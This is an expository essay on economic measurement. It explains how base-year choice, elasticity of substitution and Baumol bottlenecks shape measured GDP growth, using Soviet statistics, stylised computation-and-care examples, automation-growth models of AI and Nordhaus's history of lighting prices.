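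The pricing of new products distorted the figures more. Goods introduced after 1926/27 had no price from that year, so officials used the price at the start of mass production or the average for the first three months. If a new machine cost 4,000 rubles at first and 2,000 once the factory had learned to make it, every later machine still counted as 4,000 rubles of output. General inflation made this worse. Soviet prices at least tripled between 1928 and 1937, and products introduced in the mid-1930s entered the index at current prices, while older goods kept their 1926/27 prices. Harrison calls the resulting exaggeration "hidden inflation" and estimates that it raised the official figure for industrial production in 1955, relative to 1928, to between 2.5 and 3 times what it should have been.

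Bergson's estimates roughly separate the index effect from everything else. Official national income grew 3.86-fold between 1928 and 1937, while Bergson's estimate at 1928 factor cost grew 2.75-fold, which is lower by a factor of 1.4. This gap reflects the overpricing of new products, along with differences in coverage and in the definition of income. Bergson attributed it mainly to the new products, though Stanley Cohn's recalculations suggested that other causes also contributed. Switching from 1928 to 1937 factor cost reduces growth by a further factor of 1.7, so the choice of year mattered more than all the other problems together.

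Machinery was an exception, even though it had the most new products. After a correction for small workshops, the official series shows machinery output growing roughly tenfold between 1928 and 1937, less than the 12.6-fold growth in a Fisher index based on Moorsteen's figures. Machinery prices had stayed fairly stable or fallen, so new machines did not enter the index at inflated prices. The distortion arose when statisticians combined machinery with consumer goods, which they still valued at the old prices even though actual prices had risen steeply. Heavy industry, defence and machine-building made up 50% of industrial output in 1937 at the official fixed prices, but only 35% at the prices factories actually charged. Harrison uses this case to argue against the sceptics' habit of trusting the lowest estimate of Soviet growth.

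### What each base year measures

Both of Bergson's figures have a concrete meaning if the cost of making a unit doesn't depend on how many units the economy makes. At 1928 costs, producing the 1937 output would have required 2.75 times the resources the country used in 1928. At 1937 costs, producing the 1928 output would have required about 62% of the resources the country used in 1937, which corresponds to 1.62-fold growth in output. The early-year figure therefore measures how far the later output exceeded what the earlier economy could produce, and the late-year figure measures how easily the later economy could have produced the earlier output.

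Fenoaltea thinks that both indices are wrong. In his example, hunters catch 100 beavers worth $2 each and 200 deer worth $1 each. They then learn to catch beavers in half the time, so they catch 200, now worth $1 each, and as many deer as before. Total output rises by a half at early prices and by a third at late prices. Fenoaltea argues that it has not grown at all, because the beaver catch employs as many people as before and still exchanges for the same amount of other goods. This is a sensible way to measure an industry's economic size, but it shows no growth when the catch doubles. It also assumes that the two industries are too small to affect the general price level. Applying it to a whole economy requires an index of the general price level, and constructing that index again involves choosing weights.

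The gap between growth measured at early prices and growth measured at late prices is largest when a sector starts small and becomes very cheap. Suppose a new technology initially accounts for 1% of spending. Its price falls by 99%, its output grows a thousandfold, and nothing else changes. Total output grows 11-fold at early prices and by 10% at late prices. If buyers respond equally strongly at every stage of the price fall, an annually chained index shows growth of about 30%.

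The 11-fold figure correctly measures what today's output would have cost with yesterday's methods, assuming constant unit costs. But that assumption is least plausible for this kind of good, because producers who expanded a thousandfold would have found cheaper methods along the way. The 10% figure correctly shows how little of today's spending would be saved by going back to yesterday's output, so it is almost no guide to how hard the new goods once were to make.

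## How substitution decides measured growth when one price collapses

The 3.8-fold growth in the economy of computation and care depended on people buying 41% more computation, relative to care, each time its price halved. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage by which purchases of one good rise relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. If σ is the same at every price, halving the price multiplies relative purchases by 2^σ. The 41% increase corresponds to σ = 0.5, since 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41.

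Left and right shoes have an elasticity of substitution (σ) close to 0, because nobody buys extra left shoes however cheap they are. Two brands of flour have a very high σ, because most bakers will switch to save a few cents. When σ is 1, halving a good's relative price doubles its relative purchases, so relative spending stays the same. When σ is below 1, the good that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, and when σ is above 1, it takes a larger share.

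### Shares and prices with a constant elasticity

Preferences with the same σ at all prices are known as CES preferences, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With two goods, well-being is

U = [b₁^(1/σ) × q₁^((σ−1)/σ) + b₂^(1/σ) × q₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here q₁ and q₂ are the quantities, and b₁ and b₂ are constants that add up to 1. Shoppers do best when the ratio of the two prices equals the ratio of what one more unit of each good adds to U. Differentiating U and applying this condition gives

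q₁/q₂ = (b₁/b₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(−σ)

Multiplying both sides by p₁/p₂ turns quantities into spending, and so gives the ratio of the two expenditure shares:

s₁/s₂ = (b₁/b₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(1−σ)

When both prices are 1, the shares are simply b₁ and b₂. Because the shares must add up to 1, the first good's share at any other prices is

s₁ = b₁p₁^(1−σ) / [b₁p₁^(1−σ) + b₂p₂^(1−σ)]

The aggregate price index, P, should change at every moment by the average percentage change in prices, weighted by these shares. The formula that does this, and equals 1 at the start, is

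P = [b₁p₁^(1−σ) + b₂p₂^(1−σ)]^(1/(1−σ))

Dividing money income by P gives real output, the same result as chaining with infinitely short steps. The formula for P would require dividing by zero at σ = 1, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas case, but P approaches p₁^b₁ × p₂^b₂ as σ approaches 1.

To see what happens to growth in the long run, suppose the number of workers and their wages are fixed, and workers can move freely between the sectors. Productivity grows at a rate f in the fast sector and w in the slow one, and competition makes prices fall at the same rates. Since income is constant, output grows exactly as fast as the price index falls:

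g = s₁f + s₂w

The ratio s₁/s₂ shrinks at the rate (1 − σ)(f − w). If σ is below 1, the fast sector's share of spending falls towards zero, and growth falls towards w. If σ is exactly 1, the shares never change, and growth stays at the same weighted average. If σ is above 1, the fast sector's share rises towards one, and growth rises towards f.

### Computation and care at four elasticities

Suppose the economy has 100 workers, each earning $1. A care worker produces one unit of care every year, while a computation worker produces one unit of computation in year 0, two in year 1 and 1,024 in year 10, so the price of computation halves every year, as before.

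| σ | Output in year 10 as a multiple of year 0 | Growth in year 1 | Growth in year 10 | Computation's final share | Computation bought | Care bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 33% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 37% | 2.5% | 3% | 3,103 | 97 |
| 1 | 32 | 41% | 41% | 50% | 51,200 | 50 |
| 2 | 512 | 50% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 102,300 | 0.1 |

The technology is identical in every row. With σ = 0, people want the two goods in equal amounts, so cheap computation is useful only because it frees workers for care. Half the workforce supplied computation at the start, so once nearly all of them have moved to care, output has doubled and can hardly grow further. With σ = 2, people give up almost all their care to buy more computation. Roughly the same thing happened to candles, though it sounds absurd for care.

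The figures in the table come from the exact formula for P. Annual Fisher links would give slightly different results, with 2.6% growth in year 10 for σ = 0.5 and total growth of about 483-fold instead of 512-fold for σ = 2.

Comparing rows is a poor way to compare well-being. People in the last row have hardly any care and only twice as much computation as those in the row above, yet their output has grown 16 times as much. They have different tastes, so the value of one more unit of computation relative to care falls more slowly as they buy more.

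### The gain when a good becomes free

If σ is below 1, there is a limit to how much one good can add to output, even if its price falls to zero. Setting p₁ to zero in the formula for P removes the first term. If the good started with a share s of spending, output is then multiplied by

(1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

| Share of spending before the price falls | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
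| One third | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| One half | 2 | 4 | 1,024 |

Computation starts with half of spending, so with σ = 0.5 output can grow to at most 4 times its starting level. If the price of computation halves every year, output reaches 3.76 times that level after ten years, and further progress in computation can add only another 6%. With σ = 0.9 the limit is far higher, and output is still well below it after the same thousandfold fall in price. Output has grown 18-fold by then, and computation still takes a third of spending. When σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

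The formula assumes that the workers who used to make the free good find work elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti calculate a similar limit for automated tasks but hold everything else fixed, which gives an exponent of −σ/(1−σ). In one of their cases, σ is 0.3 and machines perform unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up a third of GDP, and output rises by just under a fifth. If the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, those tasks would have one and a half times as many workers, and output would rise by 78%. A forecast of what free cognitive labour would do to GDP therefore depends heavily on where the displaced workers go, which is easy to overlook when debating σ.

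### Wentworth's argument and Erdil's reply

John Wentworth argues that real GDP mostly tracks the goods technology has not revolutionised. In his example, people buy three units each of apples and brass at $1 per unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy fifteen units of brass and three of apples. Output triples at the old prices but rises by only 36% at the new ones. Wentworth uses the second calculation as a guide to how real GDP measures a technological revolution over long periods. Today's prices give almost no weight to a good that has become very cheap, even for the years when it mattered a great deal.

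Wentworth then applies this to AI. Some forecasters argue that AI's progress will probably be smooth because real GDP has grown smoothly through every past change in technology. He used to consider this fairly strong evidence against a sudden jump in AI, but now thinks it is almost no evidence. He thinks growth would look smooth even after a massive jump, because statisticians would calculate it at post-jump prices, and something would always remain expensive (he suggests Old Master paintings).

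Wentworth knew that BEA had switched to chaining, and after trying it himself he thought the long-run lesson was much the same. But chaining makes a large difference in his own example. Buyers respond to a tenfold fall in price with a fivefold rise in relative purchases, which implies a σ of about 0.7. If the price had fallen gradually and buyers had responded the same way throughout, a chained index would show growth of 95%. It would record the brass revolution as it happened and give brass less weight afterwards.

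Ege Erdil, a co-author of the paper on explosive growth, replied that real GDP can be a perfect measure of welfare however far prices fall. Under Cobb–Douglas preferences, utility from two goods is U = q₁^b₁ × q₂^b₂. If the quantities q₁ and q₂ grow at rates g₁ and g₂, utility grows at b₁g₁ + b₂g₂. Real GDP grows at the same rate, because the shares of spending stay at b₁ and b₂ even if the price of transistors falls a trillionfold.

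Erdil also objected to treating a fall in cost as a measure of importance. Wine of the 2058 vintage can't be bought today at any price, but it will be cheap in 2058. Its cost will have fallen by an infinite factor, yet no one will consider that a revolution. In his view, such goods have little weight in GDP because buyers give them little weight, and people would spend more on cheap electronics if they valued them more.

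Wentworth answered that a price shows only what the last unit is worth, not how important the good is as a whole. He added that his claim was about what an observer could learn from the GDP curve, which would look almost the same with or without an electronics revolution, at least if the price of electronics falls by more than their consumption rises. With two goods and fixed income, this happens when σ is below 1. Erdil's example assumes σ = 1, so much of the disagreement is about how people respond to prices.

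Erdil's welfare result still holds, and under weaker conditions than he suggested. He thought it probably required Cobb–Douglas preferences, but Trammell's condition of shared homothetic preferences is enough, and CES preferences are homothetic at every σ. *Is the output growth rate in NIPA a welfare measure?* (Durán and Licandro, 2024) finds that growth in the American accounts also reflects welfare in a dynamic two-sector model. It measures welfare by equivalent variation, the change in income that would have made people just as much better off.

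However, GDP can track welfare and still be a poor detector of technological change. At σ = 0.5, a chained index exactly tracks the welfare of people who buy computation and care, yet it shows only 2.5% growth in year 10, when the price of computation is halving as fast as ever. Erdil is right about how much that growth benefits buyers, and Wentworth is right that nobody could infer from it how quickly computation is improving.

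Wentworth's point about history still holds for technologies that account for a small share of spending. If a good with a σ of 0.5 that made up 1% of spending became free overnight, GDP would rise once by about 2% and then grow as before. That rise would be hard to distinguish from a good year's growth. Smooth GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that individual technologies improved smoothly.

His prediction about AI is much less secure. A chained index doesn't recalculate past growth at the prices that prevail after a jump. If AI made a third of everything people buy free, with σ = 0.5 and workers able to move, output would rise by 125%, which would not look smooth. A sudden jump might even look larger than a gradual one. If the whole thousandfold fall in the price of computation happened within one year, BEA's formula would calculate growth in a single Fisher link and give 8-fold growth,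 compared with 3.8-fold when the fall is spread over ten years. A jump in AI would fail to show up in GDP only if its effects were confined to goods that take a small part of spending, or if workers and machines were slow to move to other uses.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Most of the direct estimates concern production and measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite three estimates of the σ between capital and labour: 0.3 from a review by Gechert and colleagues, 0.4 to 0.5 from Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval. All are clearly below 1, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on the σ between individual tasks. When wages rise, firms can also give new tasks to machines, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves.

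These figures don't establish how consumers divide their money between, say, manufactured goods and services, but spending shares give some indication. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, find that American industries with slow productivity growth took a rising share of sales between 1948 and 2014. Those industries' relative prices tend to rise, so their growing share suggests a σ below 1. But incomes also rose over those decades, and richer households may want more healthcare and education at any price. If so, σ is closer to 1 than the shares alone suggest.

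Jones and Tonetti look at the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers as a return on their investment. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. They take the later fall as a sign that σ is below 1. This seems reasonable, but the size of the fall also matters. If computing became ten times cheaper relative to everything else while its share fell from 4.3% to 3.0%, σ would be about 0.84 in a two-good CES economy. With a σ of 0.3, the same price fall would have reduced the share to 0.9%.

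The higher figure is consistent with a σ of 0.3 between tasks because computers kept taking over new tasks, which held up their share of income even as each calculation became cheaper. A σ of 0.3 is appropriate for asking what happens if computers get better at the things they already do, while the higher figure includes the new uses that people find for them. Those new uses matter over decades, so a forecast that applies 0.3 to the whole computing sector would probably understate its contribution to growth.

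The internet boom doesn't fit either number. Computing was getting cheaper while its share rose, which at face value implies a σ above 1. So does the rise Whelan found in information-processing equipment's share of equipment spending between 1970 and 1998. But we can't tell from shares whether firms were responding to the price or wanted more computers for other reasons, such as the spread of the internet.

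### Why a single share misleads for large changes

Suppose an industry's sales equal 3% of GDP, and its productivity rises by 10%. A natural estimate is that total productivity rises by 0.3%. The economist Charles Hulten gave the conditions for this in 1978. According to an essay by Baqaee and Farhi in EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda*, it holds for any competitive economy, however complicated its supply chains, as long as the change is small. Because the industry is weighted by its sales, a supplier such as a power company counts even if it sells only to other firms.

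Small cost changes have similar effects on GDP in any two industries with equal sales, however different the industries are. Electricity production and Walmart each have sales of about 3% of American GDP, according to EconomicDynamics, but losing electricity would surely do far more damage. Suppose each is a final good with 3% of spending, and σ is 0.5 for electricity and 3 for Walmart, whose customers can shop elsewhere. A tenfold rise in costs then reduces total output by 12% if it happens in electricity and by 1.5% if it happens at Walmart. Using the 3% share as a fixed weight gives a 7% fall for both.

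When σ is below 1, a fall in a good's price also raises output by less than a proportionate rise lowers it. If electricity became ten times cheaper, output would rise by only 4%, compared with the 12% loss when it becomes ten times more expensive. The good's share grows as its price rises and shrinks as its price falls, so each further increase lowers output by more, while each further decrease raises it by less.

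Baqaee and Farhi extend Hulten's result to large changes by accounting for changes in the shares. NBER's *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* describes the change in an industry's sales relative to GDP as the key statistic for judging a large shock, because it reflects how easily buyers can find substitutes and how well the industry can expand or contract. This correction almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. In the United States, the rising shares of slow-growing industries reduced aggregate productivity growth by a cumulative 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

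Chained GDP largely avoids the error because it updates the shares every year. Forecasters can still make it, because they know a technology's share today but not its share after the price has collapsed. A forecaster who kept computation's weight at its initial 50% would predict 32-fold growth at every σ, though the correct figure ranges from 2 to 512. Even a forecaster who knows the final share can still be wrong. With σ = 0.5, applying the average of the first and last shares to the fall in price gives 6.3-fold growth instead of the correct 3.76-fold, because computation's share drops quickly at first and then stays low for most of the decade.

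### From small price changes to extreme ones

Researchers usually estimate σ from price changes of a few per cent, or a few-fold at most. Such small changes make it hard to distinguish values of σ that have very different consequences later. Suppose a good takes half of spending and its price falls by 10%. Its share becomes 49.7% if σ is 0.9 and 50.3% if σ is 1.1, a difference that ordinary noise in the data could easily hide. After a thousandfold fall in price, the share would be a third and output would have grown 18-fold if σ is 0.9, compared with two thirds and 58-fold if σ is 1.1. From then on, growth would slow in the first case and speed up in the second.

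A more serious problem is that σ may change as the price falls. Data from small price changes show how people respond near current prices, but the CES formula assumes they will respond the same way when the price is a thousand times lower. Some needs can be fully met. If everyone requires one dose of a medicine a year, cutting its price from $100 to a cent saves each person $99.99, but nobody takes a second dose. For other goods, people find new uses once the price is low enough. When a calculation cost a dollar, few people would have paid for the millions needed to sharpen a holiday photograph.

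The same good's share of GDP can rise at first and later fall. *Exponential GDP growth from linear growth in variety* discusses a picture of growth that Trammell gave in an interview. In this picture, new goods grow quickly but have tiny shares of GDP, established goods may have large shares but barely grow because people have enough of them, and goods in between contribute most to growth. In a two-good CES economy, by contrast, if a good's relative price keeps falling, its share always rises, always falls or never changes. A single σ therefore can't describe a technology whose share rises while people are discovering uses for it and falls once they have enough of it.

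## Baumol bottlenecks as a real limit and as an effect of the index

When σ is below 1, slow-improving sectors take a growing share of spending, and overall growth falls towards their rate. William Baumol described this process in the 1960s after studying the performing arts, and economists now call a slow-improving sector of this kind a Baumol bottleneck. The slowdown may be real, because people can't get much more of something they want. It may also come from the way statisticians measure the slow sector or weight the fast one.

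### Baumol's model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, distinguishes activities in which labour is a means of making the product from those in which labour is itself the product. Someone who buys an air conditioner neither knows nor cares how many hours of labour went into it, so manufacturers can keep reducing those hours. A half-hour piece for horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and an audience would object if the players tried to reduce that.

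In the model, output per worker is constant in sector 1 and grows at a rate r in sector 2. With L₁ and L₂ for the workers in each sector, and a and b as constants, output at time t is

Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)

Labour is the only cost, and both sectors pay the same wage, which rises at the rate r along with productivity in sector 2. The cost of a unit therefore stays constant in sector 2 and rises without limit in sector 1. If wages and manufacturing productivity both rise by 2% a year, the cost of an air conditioner stays the same and the cost of a concert rises by 2% a year. The concert becomes more expensive relative to air conditioners but no less affordable to someone who earns the going wage, because a unit of sector 1's output always costs the pay for 1/a hours of work.

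If buyers keep spending the same share of their money on each sector, the slow sector's output shrinks relative to the fast sector's. Baumol concludes that some of these activities may eventually vanish, and mentions stately homes and fine hand-worked furniture. This goes further than his example, in which the slow sector keeps its workers and produces as much as before. Its output falls in absolute terms only if buyers respond more strongly to its rising relative price, with σ above 1.

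If buyers instead insist on the same ratio of the two outputs, workers have to keep moving into the slow sector. With K for the initial ratio of workers in sector 1 to workers in sector 2, and a constant workforce, growth is

g = r / (1 + Ke^(rt))

This falls towards zero. Suppose half the workforce starts in each sector and r is 3%:

| Year | Workers in the slow sector | Growth | Output as a multiple of year 0 |
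|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% | 1 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.55% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.14% | 1.9 |

When σ = 0 in the economy of computation and care, output can at most double. The choice of index cannot cause this slowdown, because both outputs grow in the same proportion, so Laspeyres, Paasche and chained indices all give the same figure.

Baumol thought that an activity's technology determines which sector it belongs to, and he put retailing in the sector with slow productivity growth. He wrote that self-service and supermarkets had helped, but that retailing was by nature a service and would not allow continual gains. Jones and Tonetti's figures show that productivity in American retailing grew by 1.7% a year between 1987 and 2017, as fast as in car manufacturing. Baumol's mechanism doesn't depend on his list of slow activities, but forecasts do, and a sector's past productivity growth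 is an unreliable guide to whether it will stay slow.

### How to tell a real limit from an effect of the index

One can tell the two explanations apart by measuring well-being, or what the economy can produce, directly and without using prices as weights. If that measure also has a ceiling, the slow growth is real. If it keeps rising while measured growth fades, the slowdown is an effect of the index.

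For the economy of computation and care with σ = 0.5, the CES formula for well-being simplifies to

U = 4 / (1/q₁ + 1/q₂)

In year 0 people have 50 units of each good, so U is 100. If computation became free and unlimited, all 100 workers could provide care, and U would be 400. People would be as well off with 200 units of each good, four times what they had in year 0. They should therefore prefer five times the original quantities of both goods to unlimited computation and all the care the workforce can supply.

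Attainable output is limited too. With free computation, the economy could produce at most twice the original basket of 50 units of each good, because it would run out of care workers. The ceiling on well-being is higher, at 4 times the original level, because people get some benefit from having more computation than care. A chained index approaches the same ceiling, so its slow growth in later years reflects a real limit.

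A Paasche index fails the test because it values computation at its final price, which is almost nothing. The index approaches 2, a gain of 100%, while well-being can rise by 300%.

Even a chained index can mislead if statisticians measure a sector's output by its inputs. BEA, for example, values most government services at what they cost to provide. Suppose care workers become 2% more effective each year, through better treatments or fewer mistakes, but statisticians count only their hours. Each worker's true output doubles in 35 years. Well-being has no ceiling, and true growth settles at 2%, while official growth falls towards zero. Spending data would not reveal the error, because care takes up nearly all spending in either case, so statisticians would have to measure what the care achieved.

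Counting hours is sometimes correct, though. If an audience pays for five people to play for half an hour, those hours are the output. Baumol thought teaching was similar, since parents often judge a school by its class sizes. Service output is hard to count partly because buyers want both the labour and the result, in proportions nobody has measured.

The example also depends on fixed homothetic preferences. Suppose σ is 1, so that growth would never slow if tastes stayed the same, but the population ages and wants more care at any price. If computation's share of spending falls quickly enough, chained growth fades and total measured output has a ceiling. Well-being still rises without limit when judged by the tastes of year 0, because people then valued computation highly and its quantity keeps growing, but the gain is much smaller when judged by the tastes of the older population. The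 direct measure therefore gives a clear answer only if one can say whose tastes it should use.

### The historical drag on American growth

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, looked for these effects in American industry data for 1948–2001. Industries with slow productivity growth had rising relative prices and falling relative output, as Baumol predicted. To find the effect on the whole economy, Nordhaus compared averages of the industries' productivity growth weighted by their shares in earlier and later years. He estimated that the shift towards slow industries had lowered annual productivity growth by slightly more than half a percentage point.

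Baqaee and Farhi estimate a cumulative loss of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, an average of 0.3 points a year. The two estimates are compatible if the drag built up gradually, because its average over the period would then be about half its final size.

Neither figure measures output that better policy could have given the United States. Holding shares constant amounts to assuming that σ is 1, so the calculation compares the actual economy with a hypothetical one in which Americans bought many more manufactured goods as prices fell. In fact, they preferred to spend more of their money on services. The drag is real in that slow progress in services limited how much better off people became, but moving workers back into the faster industries would have made people worse off.

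In later work, Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi expect the drag on growth to be smaller in the future than in the past. They separate services with fast productivity growth from those with slow growth, and find that buyers substitute between the two groups fairly readily. The slowest services therefore need not come to dominate the economy.

*Revisiting Baumol's Disease* considers services that firms buy from one another, which Baumol's model also leaves out. These services can reverse the model's prediction that growth slows as workers move into industries with slower productivity growth. Suppose an economy's only final product is cars, and carmakers' productivity grows by 2% a year. They buy accounting services worth 10% of GDP from firms whose productivity grows by 1%. Weighting each industry's productivity growth by its sales relative to GDP, as Hulten's result requires, gives total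 productivity growth of 2.1%. If accounting expands to 30% of GDP, this rises to 2.3%, even though workers have moved into the slower industry. Improvements in accounting add to those in car-making because every car benefits from both. A rising share of services with slow productivity growth reduces total growth only when those services displace faster-improving products in final spending.

### Bottlenecks in a model of automation

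In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to the tasks that go into production. Machines perform a fraction β of all tasks and workers perform the rest. In a simple version, one unit of capital or labour produces one unit of any task it can do. With capital K and labour L spread evenly over their tasks, output is

Y = [β(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

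Automating another task spreads machines across more tasks but lets workers concentrate on fewer. If machines are plentiful, the workers' tasks are the bottleneck, and output approaches L × (1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)). With σ = 0.3, halving the number of tasks left to workers multiplies output by 2.7, because each remaining task has twice as many workers and fewer scarce tasks hold back production.

In this model, output grows at a constant rate if machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so automation can continue indefinitely without speeding up growth. This may help explain why electricity, engines and computers did not push American growth above its long-run average. According to Jones and Tonetti, the 2019 paper also shows that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

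In such a model, Y is the quantity of a single final product, so changes in prices and weights cannot produce a slowdown. The weak-links argument is therefore entirely about real limits. The index matters only when economists use official statistics to set the model's parameters.

### Automation in American history

Jones and Tonetti let machines and workers improve at different rates and use the model to explain American productivity since 1950. They measure growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional capital and labour don't account for. In their main equation, this growth equals a baseline rate plus the capital share of income multiplied by the difference between machines' and workers' annual rates of improvement. For private business, the baseline is −0.1%, the average capital share is 35% and machines improve 3.6 percentage points faster than workers,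 which gives the observed growth of 1.2% a year.

In this account, automating a task adds nothing by itself. A firm replaces an elevator operator once a machine costs the same, so it saves no money at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the operator would not have.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. The capital share would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%, and 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. Machines would have kept getting better at the same tasks, but those tasks would have mattered less and less to the economy.

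The calculation requires an estimate of how many tasks firms had automated at each date. No standard data exist on this, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By its estimates, machines did a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

The results are very sensitive to these judgements. Halving the estimated pace of automation cuts the lower bound on machines' lead over workers from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The lost growth also depends on σ, ranging from 57% at σ = 0.1 to 134% at σ = 0.5. A figure above 100% means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. Automation plausibly accounts for much of past growth, but the 87% figure depends too much on these assumptions to count as a measurement.

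### Simulated growth paths

Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their simulations. The economy spends part of its output on research, the resulting ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model with machines that improve as they have in private business generally, and again with machines that improve as they have in the computer industry.

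| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over workers in annual improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Initial growth in income per person | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes after the next 75 years | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

In the private-business simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines can eventually do every task makes no visible difference for about 75 years, so if the model is right, nobody could settle that question by watching GDP.

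The computer-industry simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4%, twice the long-run American average. Its dates are better read as years from the start, because the actual economy was not growing that fast. In the simulation, income explodes about 40 years after machines throughout the economy start to improve as quickly as computers have.

The strength of the feedback from output to ideas determines whether growth explodes. Call it Φ, the percentage by which an economy that is 1% larger, and so does more research, eventually raises output per worker. If the workforce grows at a rate n, output per worker eventually grows at

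g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

as long as Φ is below 1. Above 1, the feedback sustains itself and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. With the workforce growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives eventual growth of 19%, but a Φ of 0.90 would give only 9%. Historical data can't determine Φ that precisely.

In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.5 and obtained a Φ of 1.40 for private business. Growth in their model then exploded even if people always had some tasks left, as long as the share of tasks left to them shrank towards zero. In the March draft they changed σ to 0.3, and growth no longer exploded in that case. The forecast for 2060 changed much less, with income 19% above trend in the January draft and 13% in March. The model is therefore much more informative about the next few decades, if automation continues at its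 historical pace, than about long-run growth.

### Near-free software

A simpler calculation shows how little GDP can gain from an abundance of one input. Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2% of American GDP and ask what would happen if machines could perform all its tasks with infinite productivity. The one-time gain in GDP is about 2% with σ = 0.5 and 0.9% with σ = 0.3.

These figures again assume that displaced workers don't take other jobs. If the programmers moved to the remaining tasks, GDP would rise by about 4% with σ = 0.5 and 2.9% with σ = 0.3. All four figures are still small for a technology with infinite productivity.

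The 2% share is more open to question because it comes from the publishing industries, which include software companies but not the programmers who work for banks, retailers or hospitals. Counting those programmers would raise the estimated gain roughly in proportion to the added share. The calculation also leaves out new tasks people might give to software once it is free, and any effect on the pace of research.

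*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the same point with computers. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes the essay as a strong case for modest effects in the medium term. Jones still considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth. In slides for a talk on the essay, he expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

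### Automating the last tasks

All these ceilings depend on some task remaining slow. If machines can do everything, including building more machines, the number of workers stops limiting output, and the argument for slow growth no longer applies. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and growth explodes in their simulations when machines take over the last tasks. But they argue that nearly all the bottlenecks must be removed before growth becomes very fast, which takes decades at any pace of automation seen so far.

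Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, mainly because it predicts earlier automation. With σ = 0.3, a steady capital share and workers who improve by 0.5% a year, output per worker grows by 30% a year only if machines take over about a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year. The historical rate is 1.7% in private business and about 4% in the computer industry. At a fifth a year, machines would take over almost nine tenths of today's human tasks within a decade. Explosive growth is consistent with the weak-links model if AI automates tasks that quickly.

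Some tasks may never be automated. Jones and Tonetti's examples are calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. For some of these, the obstacle is technical and may not last. For sport, the obstacle is that spectators want to watch people, much as Baumol's audience wants to hear live musicians, and better machines won't change that. If such tasks remain, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, about 0.5% a year in the simulations.

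But even a permanent bottleneck of this kind can leave room for an enormous expansion first. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, workers still do 19% of tasks. If that share fell to 3% and stayed there, with machines unlimited in all other tasks and σ = 0.3, output per worker could rise about 18-fold. That rise would take about 145 years at 2% annual growth, or 11 years at 30%.

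## What the price histories of lighting and computation show

The economist William Nordhaus traced the price of light back to the wood fire and the price of computation back to pencil-and-paper arithmetic. Both prices fell enormously, and conventional price indices missed much of the fall. Such errors understate real GDP growth in proportion to each product's share of spending.

### Measuring the price of light

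In his 1996 history of lighting, Nordhaus measured light in lumen-hours, because people buy candles and electricity for the light they give. A lumen is a unit of light output, and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. A 60-watt filament bulb gives about 860 lumens, so it produces 1,000 lumen-hours in about 70 minutes.

For ancient sources, Nordhaus made the measurements himself. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 20 pounds of wood, which lasted three hours, and recorded the light with a Minolta meter. He then lit a Roman oil lamp filled with sesame oil and measured its glow in the same way. Dividing a source's light by the power it uses gives its efficiency. These are some of his estimates, from Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*:

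| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Whale oil | 0.13 |
| Early town-gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

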